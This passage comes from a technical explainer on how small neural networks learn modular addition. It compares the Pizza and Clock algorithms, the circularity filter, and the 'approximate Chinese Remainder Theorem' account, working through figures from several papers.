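One change replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smooth version of it. This could have mattered because the Pizza needs absolute values, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| exactly. GeLU(x) + GeLU(−x) is close to |x| except near zero. For example, it is 2.99 when x = 3 but 0.68 when x = 1.

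Another change gave the two inputs separate embeddings, so the network had 118 vectors to learn and the number 8 could have a different vector in each position. Training often aligned the two sets of circles anyway, but in one Pizza network the alignment was imperfect. On one of its circles, the first input's 6 was at nearly the same point as the second input's 3, and the correct logit was close to its maximum for that pair. With a shared embedding, the maximum occurs when a and b are equal. This fits the Pizza account, since the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on where the two points lie, not on the numbers themselves.

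The last change was to add an equals sign after the two numbers and read the answer there. With this change, b's embedding no longer has a direct route to the output through the skip connection. The transition still occurs, so that route can't be its cause.

### Changing the learning rule

Some training choices greatly change a network's internals without switching it from one algorithm to the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* varied the learning rule in its attention-free networks for p = 31. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the researchers held back 40% of the pairs for testing.

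The standard rule in these experiments computes a gradient for every weight by backpropagation and passes it to Adam, a widely used optimizer. The size of the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights measures how strong a learning signal the neuron receives. These signals are very unequal under the standard rule. The researchers evened them out in the first hidden layer by changing each signal's size but not its direction:

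new size = (1 − β) × old size + β × average size.

For three neurons with signals of size 4, 1 and 1, the average is 2. At β = 0.5 the sizes become 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and at β = 1 all three become 2.

They then estimated how many neurons the network uses from the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. This estimate is the square of the sum of the sizes, divided by the sum of their squares. For example, four neurons with weight sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 2² / 2 = 2, while sizes 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 4² / 10 = 1.6.

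Full equalization raised the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer from about 154 to 254, out of 256. Under the standard rule, about 84 neurons had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average size, and under equalization none did. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

Outgoing weights make the neurons' contributions look more even than they are. Removing each neuron in turn and applying the same formula to the average change in the correct logit gives an effective number of about 108 under the standard rule and 205 under equalization. The increase is still large, but the neurons in the equalized network are far from equally important.

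Unlike the attention-rate experiments, this study isolated a cause. Its version of Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling the total, so when a neuron's signal is weak, decay dominates its update and its weights shrink. When the researchers adjusted only each neuron's decay, the effective number again reached 254. When they equalized the signals but kept each neuron's ratio of signal to decay unchanged, it stayed at about 147.

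### The same computation in more neurons

Equalization doesn't appear to have changed the algorithm. The logit tests in *Grokking Can Be Steered* favoured the Clock formula over the Pizza formula under either rule. Logit correlations between networks trained with different rules were also between 0.43 and 0.47, about the same as the 0.45 between networks trained with the standard rule from different starting weights.

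One difference did appear. The researchers kept only the strongest of the 15 distinguishable frequencies in the incoming weights and measured accuracy:

| Frequencies kept | Standard rule | Equalized |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% |
| 12 | 100% | 96% |

The equalized network spreads its computation over more frequencies and more neurons, which is compatible with the same algorithm running on more circles. But the Clock formula leaves much of the variation in the logits unexplained under both rules. The checks therefore establish a shared Fourier computation but don't explain everything either network does.

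Spreading the computation out has practical effects:

| Test | Standard rule | Equalized |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy while deleting up to 80% of neurons at random | 67% | 77% |
| Same, deleting neurons with the largest outgoing weights first | 33% | 58% |
| Most damaging deletions needed to bring accuracy below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy still at 90% | 62% | 20% |
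| Further training needed to reach 90% on subtraction | 640 epochs | 1,540 epochs |

The equalized network withstands damage better because it depends less on any one neuron. The standard network is easier to prune because many of its neurons do almost nothing. This pruning advantage is smaller when the researchers choose which neurons to remove by their effect on the training loss rather than by the size of their weights. With the loss-based method, they could remove 191 neurons from the standard network and 160 from the equalized one before accuracy fell below 90%.

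The equalized network's lower starting accuracy could explain only part of that gap, because a gap remains in networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where both versions started at 99.8%. To keep accuracy at 95% after pruning, the standard networks needed 33 to 98 neurons and the equalized ones needed 138 to 229. The number of neurons in a pruned circuit is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

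Subtraction uses the same circles as addition but combines the angles differently. A new network needed 1,410 epochs to learn it, so earlier training on addition helped the standard network but not the equalized one. Much of the standard network's advantage came from its nearly unused neurons. Deleting them before training on subtraction increased the epochs it needed from 652 to 1,204, which removed two-thirds of its lead over the equalized network in that experiment.

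Spare neurons don't help with every new task. Both networks learned multiplication more slowly than a new network did. The standard network needed 204 epochs and the equalized one 224 to learn a + b + 7, which requires only relabelling the answers.

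## Solutions that fit neither description

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues left most of the networks they trained out of their comparison of Pizzas and Clocks, keeping only those whose embeddings form clean circles. Later work explains some of the excluded networks and also describes networks that solve the task with many more circles than Models A and B.

### The filter and what it removed

The filter is a score named circularity. It treats each of the first four principal components of the embedding as a list of p values, one per number, and finds how much of the list's variation comes from its strongest frequency:

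share = max over k of 2|V_k|² / (p × Σv²).

Here v stands for the values in the list and V_k for their Fourier transform at frequency k. Circularity is the average of the four shares, so it is 1 when all four components are pure waves. Zhong and colleagues count a network as circular if it scores at least 99.5%. A network with three perfect components and one at 97% would fail, because its average is 99.25%.

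| Layers in the transformer | Share of networks that passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The filter didn't cause the shift from Pizza to Clock, because the shift also appeared in the variants with separate embeddings and with an equals sign, which had no filter because circularity isn't well defined for them. But gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance are of little use for determining how a network works if its embedding has no circles.

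Zhong and colleagues show two of the excluded networks but leave their analysis to future work. The first component of one looks like a straight line once the numbers are reordered. The other network traces a three-dimensional curve resembling a Lissajous figure, the shape produced by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other.

The paper defines a non-circular algorithm as one whose embeddings form no circle on any plane. The filter examines only four directions, so a network can fail it even if its embeddings do form circles.

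### How a circular network can fail

Principal component analysis ranks directions by spread, not by frequency. If two circles have the same size, the numbers spread equally in all four of their directions, and the analysis can return any mixture of them. Each component then contains two waves, and the score can fall to 50%. Turning the axes by just over 4° is enough to fail the test, even though the network's computation hasn't changed.

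The sizes don't have to match exactly if the circles also overlap slightly. Suppose each direction of the smaller circle has a cosine of 0.05 with one direction of the larger, and is otherwise at right angles to it. (Two random directions in 128 dimensions overlap by more than this more often than not.) If the smaller circle is r times the size of the larger, the components turn by an angle t, where tan 2t = 0.1r / (1 − r²), and circularity is cos² t:

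| Size of the smaller circle | Circularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | passes |
| 0.8 | 98.8% | fails |
| 0.9 | 95.2% | fails |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | fails |

A network with only one strong circle would fail too, because its third and fourth components would be mostly noise.

Neither calculation shows how many of the excluded networks were ordinary. Applying the Fourier transform to the whole embedding, as Nanda and colleagues did for p = 113, would help settle this. A few strong frequencies would suggest that the principal components had mixed several circles together, rather than something else, which a broad spread would suggest. Zhong and colleagues don't report this test for the excluded runs.

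### Mismatched pairs of components

McCracken and colleagues say in an appendix that they answer all the open problems about non-circular embeddings. Their evidence is one network without attention, trained with p = 91. Its first and second principal components have frequency 35, the third and fourth have frequency 8, and the fifth and sixth have frequency 25. Plotting the first component against the second gives a circle, but plotting it against the third gives a Lissajous curve.

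A plot of the first three components will show a Lissajous-like curve even in a network with perfect circles, because the third component belongs to a different circle from the first two.

But it doesn't explain why networks fail the filter. Circularity scores each component separately, so a network whose components are all pure waves passes, whatever their frequencies. A failing network must have impure components, and the appendix includes no test of whether these come from mixed circles.

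The line is harder to dismiss, because when 59 values rise in equal steps, their strongest frequency accounts for only 61% of the variation. A line would also suit a different algorithm, which adds two positions as ordinary numbers and subtracts p when the total is too large. But nobody has shown that the network with the line-like component does this, so its algorithm remains unexplained.

### Networks without attention in the 2023 study

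Zhong and colleagues also trained several networks without attention, with 256 values per embedding and 256 neurons per layer. Sum networks with two ReLU layers generally had lower distance irrelevance and higher circularity than those with one, which made them more Pizza-like. They suggest that the extra layer causes the difference. If so, depth doesn't consistently affect circularity, since transformers with more than one layer passed the circularity filter much less often.

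The two-layer sum network whose weights were examined ran several Pizzas in parallel, so it doesn't use a new algorithm. Another version applied the first layer's weights to each embedding separately and added the results before the ReLU. It behaved almost the same, as expected, since the only difference is that the layer's constant term is added twice.

The concatenation network was very different. Besides its high distance irrelevance, it was more likely to be non-circular than the one-layer sum network.

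Concatenation may lead to different results because it gives each input its own weights. To test this, Zhong and colleagues gave a one-layer sum network a separate embedding for each input, but the results were roughly the same as with a shared embedding. The sum network with separate embeddings can represent the same functions as the concatenated network. With 256 values per embedding and only 59 numbers, either design can give every neuron any response to a and any response to b. The difference between their results must therefore come from which solutions training tends to find.

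Neurons with unequal shifts for a and b can explain the high distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found that the inputs to such neurons form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Whether this counts as a different algorithm depends on whether a Clock has to multiply its inputs. No one has yet explained why so many concatenation networks failed the circularity test.

### Networks that use every frequency

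Some networks have no embedding. They receive each number as a one-hot input, a list of p values that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's position, so each neuron has its own weight for every number.

With one hidden layer, such networks use all of the roughly p/2 distinguishable frequencies, or 29 for p = 59. Gromov's 2023 solution with squaring neurons does this, with one frequency per neuron. According to McCracken and colleagues, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2024) that it has the largest possible margin, which is the lead of the right answer's logit over the highest wrong one. The proof limits the size of the weights, since a network could otherwise increase its margin by scaling them up. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* notes that the limit uses a non-standard measure of size.

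McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer removed most of the frequencies. They trained networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on moduli from 59 to 66, using the same learning rate and weight decay throughout. The number of frequencies left was in line with their bound on how many a network needs. The effect of the embedding explains why earlier studies found only three to seven frequencies in networks with one hidden layer, since those networks had trainable embeddings.

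The drop is puzzling because using more frequencies works better when the number of neurons is fixed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* compared hand-built networks with p = 23, 128 neurons and weights of the same size:

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the drop occurs. Weight decay may be part of the reason. Without an embedding, it penalizes only the total strength of a neuron's input weights, regardless of how many frequencies share it. With an embedding, the input weights are the product of two tables, and weight decay penalizes both. For a given total strength, the smallest possible penalty is then about √(29/4), or 2.7, times as large with 29 equal circles as with four. This argument doesn't directly apply to the second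 hidden layer, where a ReLU separates the two tables.

### How single-frequency neurons combine

A network that uses all the frequencies can still follow a familiar algorithm. The p = 23 network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* adds its one-hot inputs, so each neuron applies the same shift φ to a and b, and training gives its outgoing weights the shift 2φ. The paper's analysis uses neurons that square their input. This is a reasonable substitute here, since replacing the ReLU with a square after training left accuracy at 100%. Each neuron then adds the following to the logit for c, up to a constant factor:

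cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) × [cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(w_k c + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the square brackets is the useful signal, and it is the same for every neuron with frequency k. The other two depend on φ and cancel if the neurons' shifts are suitably spread. Three neurons with shifts of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough.

What remains is the Pizza's pattern with a squared factor, and adding up all the frequencies doesn't remove that factor's effect. It produces false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b. For 8 + 6 with p = 23, the logits are proportional to:

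| Candidate | Logit |
|---|---|
| 14 (correct) | 10.5 |
| 16 and 12 (twice 8 and twice 6) | 4.75 |
| Any other | −1 |

The right answer always scores at least p/4 higher than the false peaks on this scale, so the network never chooses them. An accompanying pizza, the circle with doubled angles that supports a main circle, would lower exactly these two peaks, because its formula subtracts one wave centred on 2a and another centred on 2b. This network is therefore best described as 11 copies of a Pizza-like computation.

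### Square waves instead of smooth ones

Some of these networks learn weights that are not smooth waves. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 97, with the two one-hot inputs concatenated and one hidden layer of 256 neurons. In most neurons, the input weights jump between a high and a low value, with intermediate values only near the jumps. These neurons' main frequencies are spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48.

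A square wave gets 81% of its power from its main frequency and the rest from odd multiples of that frequency. An embedding made of square waves would therefore fail the circularity test by a wide margin. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* found a much weaker version of this effect in neurons' input weights, which had small components at three and five times their main frequency.

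The change of shape hardly affects the answers. Swaroop extracted each neuron's main frequency and shifts, then replaced its weights with ideal waves:

| Input weights | Output weights | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | As trained | 99.98% |
| Cosine waves | Cosine waves | 99.96% |
| Square waves | Cosine waves | 99.92% |
| Square waves | Square waves | 98.40% |

So the square-wave networks carry out essentially the same computation as networks with smooth waves and unequal shifts.

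In their neurons, the shift of the outgoing weights equals the sum of the two input shifts. The doubled angle in a Pizza neuron is the special case in which the input shifts are equal.

The rule also appears in networks that fail the task. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, the trained networks got 0.40% of held-out pairs right, but replacing their weights with square input waves and cosine output waves raised their accuracy to 95.8%. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network already encoded while memorizing.

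That may be too strong a claim, because most of the accuracy comes from the ideal waves. A hand-built network of the same size with randomly chosen shifts reaches 98.5% if it follows the rule. The experiment therefore mainly shows that many neurons still follow the rule, not that the noisy network contains a nearly complete solution.

### Why training produces these neurons

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives both the waves and the rule for the shifts from the training data. Raising a by 1 always moves the right answer by 1, and waves are the patterns that keep their form when every number moves by 1. So while the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron grows or shrinks almost independently of the others.

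At one frequency, a neuron has three strengths, one for its weights on a, one for its weights on b and one for its outgoing weights. Each grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it. If the shifts already follow the rule and all three strengths equal m, this simplifies to

growth rate of m = Cm² − λm,

where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the data and the type of neuron. A frequency that starts below λ/C dies out, and one that starts above it grows faster and faster. Without weight decay, a frequency that starts 10% stronger than its rival runs away to infinity in this approximation by the time the rival has grown elevenfold. Real weights don't become infinite, since the approximation fails once they are large, but the head start explains why one frequency comes to dominate each neuron.

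In the paper's experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, while the few that grew were dominated by one frequency. With 10% of the labels wrong and no weight decay, the networks memorized the training pairs and got none of the held-out pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, they got almost all the held-out pairs right, and with 0.001 they failed to learn.

McCracken and colleagues found neurons that don't fit this account in about a quarter of their p = 91 networks without attention. These neurons, which they named fine-tuning neurons, combine several frequencies. One group combines the frequencies 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42, all multiples of 7. Because 91 is 7 × 13, these neurons respond only to each input's remainder when divided by 13. Deleting all four neurons in the group barely changed the network's accuracy, so they add at most a little to its main computation. It is not yet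 clear what they contribute.

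## The case for one shared algorithm

In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention all use the same algorithm, which they named the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. On their account, each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one circle. Different numbers are close together on different circles, so the network finds the answer by combining several circles.

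### Adding with remainders

The ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. Because 3 and 4 have no common factor, each number from 0 to 11 leaves a different pair of remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. To add two numbers modulo 12, one can therefore add their remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately, then find the number that matches both results. For example, 8 leaves remainders 2 and 0, and 6 leaves 0 and 2, so their sum leaves 2 and 2. From 0 to 11, the numbers that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both lists, so 8 + 6 = 2 mod 12.

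Each of these sets is a coset, which here means all the numbers on the ring that leave the same remainder when divided by some divisor of p. Some circles put a whole coset at a single point. With p = 12, the circle with k = 4 has only three points, and 2, 5, 8 and 11 share one of them. On the circle with k = 3, the numbers 2, 6 and 10 share a point. If each circle gives candidate c the logit cos(w_k(a+b−c)), the logits from these two circles add up to 2 for the right answer and to 1 or less for every other candidate.

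This doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, because no two numbers share a point on any of its circles.

### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues replace numbers that share a point with numbers that are near each other. For p = 59 and k = 15, the step d from one neighbour to the next is 4, because 15 × 4 = 60, one more than 59.

Each step of 4 moves 6.1° around this circle. The nearest numbers to 0 are 4, 8 and 12 on one side and 55, 51 and 47 on the other. A run such as 51, 55, 0, 4, 8 is an approximate coset, a set of numbers within a few steps of d from a central number. Although 1 is next to 0 in ordinary counting, it isn't in this set because it is fifteen steps away, at 91.5°. The number 2 is almost opposite 0, at 183°.

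If k and p share a factor, one divides both by it before finding d. Each step then leads from one exact coset to the next, so exact cosets are a special case of the same construction.

Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and 44 is the mirror image of 15. For 8 + 6 with p = 59, these are the candidates within two steps of the right answer on each:

| Frequency | Step | Candidates within two steps of 14 |
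|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 6, 10, **14**, 18, 22 |
| 17 | 7 | 0, 7, **14**, 21, 28 |
| 3 | 20 | 33, 53, **14**, 34, 54 |

Only 14 appears in more than one row. The network adds logits instead of comparing sets, but the effect is similar because only the right answer scores near the maximum on all three circles.

The algorithm resembles the ordinary Chinese remainder theorem less closely than its name suggests. In the ordinary theorem, the remainder after division by 3 leaves four candidates modulo 12, and a second remainder is needed to choose between them. With a prime modulus, a single circle already identifies the right answer, but only by a tiny margin, which additional circles increase.

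### Simple neurons

The account depends on first-layer neurons being simple, with inputs of the form

cos(w_k a + φ₁) + cos(w_k b + φ₂),

and no product of the two waves.

Relabelling the numbers by step size makes neurons of different frequencies comparable. For example, a wave with frequency k = 15 completes fifteen cycles over 0, 1, 2, ... but only one over 0, 4, 8, 12, .... After relabelling, two simple neurons differ only in the height and shift of their waves.

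McCracken and colleagues state a theorem that simple neurons are active, meaning that the ReLU outputs a positive value, only on approximate cosets. Suppose the wave in a peaks at a = s and the wave in b peaks at b = t. Each step of d moves exactly one place around the circle, so if a is j steps from s, the first wave has the value cos(2πj/p), which is close to 1 when j is small and falls as j grows. The same holds for b. The neuron's outgoing weights follow a third wave of the same frequency, which peaks at c = s + t, so the neuron adds most to candidates within a few steps of s + t.

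This theorem adds little to the definition of a simple neuron. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoid satisfies it, and that the proof is short because of how they defined approximate cosets. It is also an overstatement to say that a simple neuron is active only on an approximate coset. When b is exactly at its peak, the wave in b contributes 1, so a simple neuron with no constant term stays at least slightly active for all 59 values of a. Over all input pairs, it is active about half the time. Its strongest responses do fall on approximate cosets, but the case for a shared algorithm depends on the measurements showing that neurons in trained networks are simple.

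### How many frequencies are enough

How many circles does a network need? McCracken and colleagues assume m circles of equal weight, each contributing cos(w_k(a+b−c)) to the logit for c. The right answer then scores m. They want it to lead every wrong answer by more than δm, where δ is a fraction between 0 and 1. They also assume that the frequencies are random, and write ρ for the probability that a random choice achieves this lead. Their condition is

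m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

A wrong answer scores close to the right one only if the two are near each other on all m circles. Near its peak, a cosine is roughly 1 minus half the square of the angle, so the wrong answers that score too close to the right one lie inside a small ball around it in m-dimensional space. The ball's share of the space shrinks exponentially as m grows, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p, so the required m grows like the logarithm of p.

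With ρ = 0.5, the term 2 ln(2 − 2ρ) is zero. For p = 59, the numerator is 2 × 4.078 = 8.155. At δ = 0.1, the denominator is 2.447, so m must exceed 3.33, which means at least 4 frequencies. At δ = 0.5, the denominator falls to 0.838, which raises the minimum to 10 frequencies.

| Required lead (δ) | Frequencies for p = 59 | Frequencies for p = 4,999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.156 | 5 | 9 |
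| 0.5 | 10 | 21 |

The middle row uses δ = π/e³, which McCracken and colleagues chose because it reduces the condition to m > ln p. Raising the certainty ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 at δ = 0.1 increases the count for p = 59 only from 4 to 5.

The formula relies on several approximations and isn't exact for small networks. In a direct count of the cases for p = 59 and δ = 0.1, two random frequencies achieve the required lead 41% of the time, and three do so more than 80% of the time. Three frequencies are therefore enough for ρ = 0.5, and Model A also has three main circles.

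### Comparing the bound with trained networks

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in networks without attention for moduli up to 4,999, and in both kinds of transformer for moduli up to 4,013. The average count grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus p. For moduli of 89 and 91, it was close to ln p, or about 4.5. In a later abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report that transformers with constant and learned attention follow the same logarithmic curve with nearly identical constants.

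The shape of this curve is better evidence than the counts. McCracken and colleagues say it isn't clear which values of δ and ρ describe real networks, and for p = 59, reasonable choices of δ can give anywhere from 4 to 10 frequencies. Earlier studies had found 3 to 7, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. The shape isn't a clean test either, because the training settings changed with the modulus. In the networks without attention, weight decay was 2,000 times weaker for p = 4,999 than for p = 59, and the number of neurons grew in proportion to p.

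Transformers trained on modular multiplication learn a similar number of frequencies. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 112. For example, 3 × 9 = 3¹ × 3² = 3³. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, the embedding had four strong frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons were each dominated by a single frequency. Follow-up runs with ten primes from 59 to 113 gave four to seven frequencies.

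The condition gives a sufficient number of frequencies, so a network that uses more doesn't contradict it. One-hidden-layer networks without an embedding use all the available frequencies, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes another case, in which the neurons spread almost evenly over them. These networks don't use the shared algorithm if a small number of frequencies is part of it, and if it isn't, the logarithmic counts provide little evidence about whether the algorithm is shared.

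### Are the neurons really simple?

To test whether neurons are simple, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each design at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, all with p = 59. They fitted a single frequency to each neuron's input. The fit was good for the vast majority of neurons in all three designs. It improved with width because the traces of other frequencies in narrow networks faded in wider ones.

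They also replaced the neurons' inputs with the fitted waves and measured accuracy again. For networks without attention, which had one to four hidden layers, they did this in every layer. They repeated it over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten networks for each combination, and counted a combination as a success only if all ten kept 100% accuracy. A large part of the grid passed, so those networks didn't need whatever the fitted waves left out to get the right answers.

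In transformers, simple waves alone passed this test only in the first layer. In later layers, McCracken and colleagues needed both simple waves and waves in a+b. This means that deep transformers start to form the sum in earlier layers than deep networks without attention, which kept perfect accuracy with simple waves up to their last hidden layer. But a wave in a+b after the first ReLU doesn't show that the network uses a Clock, since the ReLU can produce such a wave from a plain sum.

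Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast these fits with those of Nanda and colleagues, who described neurons with degree-2 polynomials, which include products of the waves for the two numbers being added. The two results are compatible because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, while the later fits are of the neurons' inputs, before it. For a simple neuron with no constant term, a degree-2 polynomial explains 98.6% of the variation in its output. We would therefore expect simple neurons to produce the polynomial fits from 2023, so those fits are not evidence that attention had already multiplied the waves.

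A good fit to the simple form rules out a neuron that receives mainly products, but not one that receives some. If a neuron's input also contained a wave in a+b, one-third the height of each of the other two waves, the simple form would still explain 95% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found such mixed neurons, though only a few, in the first layer of networks with learned attention.

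The networks that Zhong and colleagues released show the same pattern. In Model A, McCracken and colleagues found a group of neurons with frequency 15, which corresponds to the mirror image of the circle that Zhong and colleagues had labelled 44. If one of these neurons responds strongly to a number, it also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, as expected from the step size. After relabelling, the neurons looked like simple neurons from a network without attention. The results for the released Clock network looked similar. These comparisons are plots of a few neurons and groups, so they illustrate the claim more than they test it.

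### Do networks prefer exact cosets?

If networks use something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem, we might expect them to favour exact cosets whenever the modulus has some. To test this, McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks with one or four hidden layers and p = 66 (2 × 3 × 11). All the designs favoured frequencies with exact cosets. Networks without attention also needed fewer neurons for frequencies 22 and 33, which map the numbers to only three and two points respectively.

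There was no such preference for p = 91 (7 × 13) or p = 89 (a prime). Across 100,000 random starts of networks without attention, the frequencies were spread evenly for both moduli.

McCracken and colleagues call the preference at 66 strong evidence for the algorithm, because networks tend towards the theorem's method. They also call the even spread at 91 and 89 strong evidence, because it suggests that networks treat exact and approximate cosets alike. Each reading is sensible alone, but if both a preference and its absence support the hypothesis, neither result tests it. The results could still be consistent if favouring exact cosets helps only when they are very coarse. With two or three points on a circle, the nearest wrong point scores −1 or −0.5. The exact cosets at p = 91 lie on 7 or 13 points, where the nearest wrong point still scores 0.62 or 0.89. McCracken and colleagues didn't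 test this explanation.

At p = 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned frequency 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the ordinary Chinese remainder theorem's requirement that the divisors have no common factor, because related frequencies would raise the logits of the same wrong answers. An explanation based on error correction would also predict this pattern, without involving remainders.

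### What the shared description leaves open

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem specifies what neurons respond to and how the frequencies combine. It doesn't specify how a network gets from a and b to a+b on one circle. Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the two algorithms by that step, arguing that the Clock has to multiply the inputs while the Pizza needs only absolute values.

A network that multiplied the inputs before they reached its neurons would also fit the description. Its neurons would receive a wave in a+b, so they would respond most strongly when the sum was in some approximate coset. Each circle would still favour candidates near the right answer, and several circles together would single it out. So the fact that both kinds of network match the description is no evidence that they form the sum in the same way.

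The frequency bound has the same gap. It assumes logits of the form cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's formula, without considering how the network produces them. In a Pizza, each circle's contribution also shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite points on the circle, so the right answer can have a smaller lead on some pairs than the bound assumes.

The finding about simple neurons is much more informative. If attention multiplied the inputs, as Zhong and colleagues describe, the first-layer neurons in a Clock network would receive waves in a+b, and the simple form would fit them badly, but it fits nearly all of them well. This suggests that the ReLU does most of the multiplying used to form the sum in both kinds of network. So the best evidence for one algorithm is that networks with learned attention seem to do what Pizza networks do, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the Chinese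 Remainder Theorem.

In the later abstract, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and call Clock and Pizza instances of one mechanism, with "Pizza" neurons in the first layer of both kinds of network and "Clock" interactions in the later layers and the logits. This changes the meaning of "Clock", which Zhong and colleagues used for a way of computing the summed angle before the neurons. Any network that solves the task with circles ends up with logits that depend on a+b, so by the newer usage every such network is partly a Clock.

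### What would count against it

The paper by McCracken and colleagues appeared in the peer-reviewed main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Their follow-up on the shapes of representations appeared in 2026 at ICLR, another leading conference. Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Not all other researchers have adopted the unified view. Nguyen cites it but still describes the Clock and the Pizza as two solutions to the same task.

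The shared description and the claim about simple neurons could each be wrong without the other being wrong. A network whose neurons aren't periodic would contradict the description, and the 2023 network with a line-like embedding might be one. McCracken and colleagues attribute all non-circular embeddings to principal components that come from different frequencies, but their evidence is from another network. The logarithmic count would be wrong if the number of frequencies grew in proportion to p in networks with an embedding.

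A group of first-layer neurons that receive mainly waves in a+b would contradict the claim about simple neurons, but not the broader description. Nguyen's multiplication network may be worth checking for this. When its neurons' responses are plotted in order of the exponents, they form diagonal stripes, which Nguyen takes to mean that the responses depend on the sum of the two exponents. A simple neuron would produce separate patches, because its response also depends on the difference. Nguyen shows only a few neurons and doesn't fit the two forms to their inputs, so the stripes don't yet establish a counterexample.

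## The case for one shared geometry

If the first-layer neurons are simple in both Clock and Pizza networks, the neurons for one frequency can together form only a few shapes. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues worked out which shapes these are. They concluded that constant and learned attention lead to equivalent representations, and that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

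### From single neurons to one shape

The researchers first group a network's neurons by main frequency. Suppose a network with p = 59 has 100 neurons for frequency k. For each pair (a, b), the inputs to these neurons are the coordinates of one point in a 100-dimensional space. The 3,481 pairs give a cloud of 3,481 points.

A simple neuron receives cos(w_k a + φ₁) + cos(w_k b + φ₂), where the shifts φ₁ and φ₂ vary from neuron to neuron. Expanding both cosines gives

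cos(w_k a) cos φ₁ − sin(w_k a) sin φ₁ + cos(w_k b) cos φ₂ − sin(w_k b) sin φ₂.

Every neuron combines the same waves in a and b, with different coefficients, so four numbers determine all 100 coordinates. The first two, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), place a on a circle, and the other two place b on a second circle. The two positions are independent, so the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

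If each neuron has the same shift φ for both inputs, the expression simplifies to

[cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b)] cos φ − [sin(w_k a) + sin(w_k b)] sin φ.

In this case, two numbers are enough to locate each point in the cloud, and they are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. The cloud is a flat disc, as in the Pizza algorithm.

These are the two cases of the theorem that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove. They also point out that the disc is a projection of the torus, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs, (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄), gives the disc's coordinates. The projection loses information. For example, on the 12-point circle, (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus, but both map to the centre of the disc.

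### Between disc and torus

The theorem assigns a cluster to the disc only if the two shifts are exactly equal. Trained networks can have shifts that are nearly equal, and the torus is then almost flat. If a neuron's two shifts differ by Δ, its input splits into a part in the disc's plane, with strength cos(Δ/2), and a part outside it, with strength sin(Δ/2). The plane therefore holds a share cos²(Δ/2) of the variation. With p = 59, one step around the circle is 6.1°:

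| Difference between the two shifts | Share of variation in the disc's plane |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 step | 99.7% |
| 2 steps | 98.9% |
| 5 steps | 93.1% |
| 10 steps | 74.2% |
| Random | 50% on average |

So disc and torus are the ends of a continuous range, and the measurements have to show where a network lies on it.

The theorem also can't establish that real networks don't use the Clock, which is a question for experiments. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remark that the Clock is impossible under the theorem's assumptions, but one of those assumptions is that the neurons are simple. A simple neuron's input has no wave in a+b, so the assumption itself excludes the Clock.

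### A disc in a released Clock network

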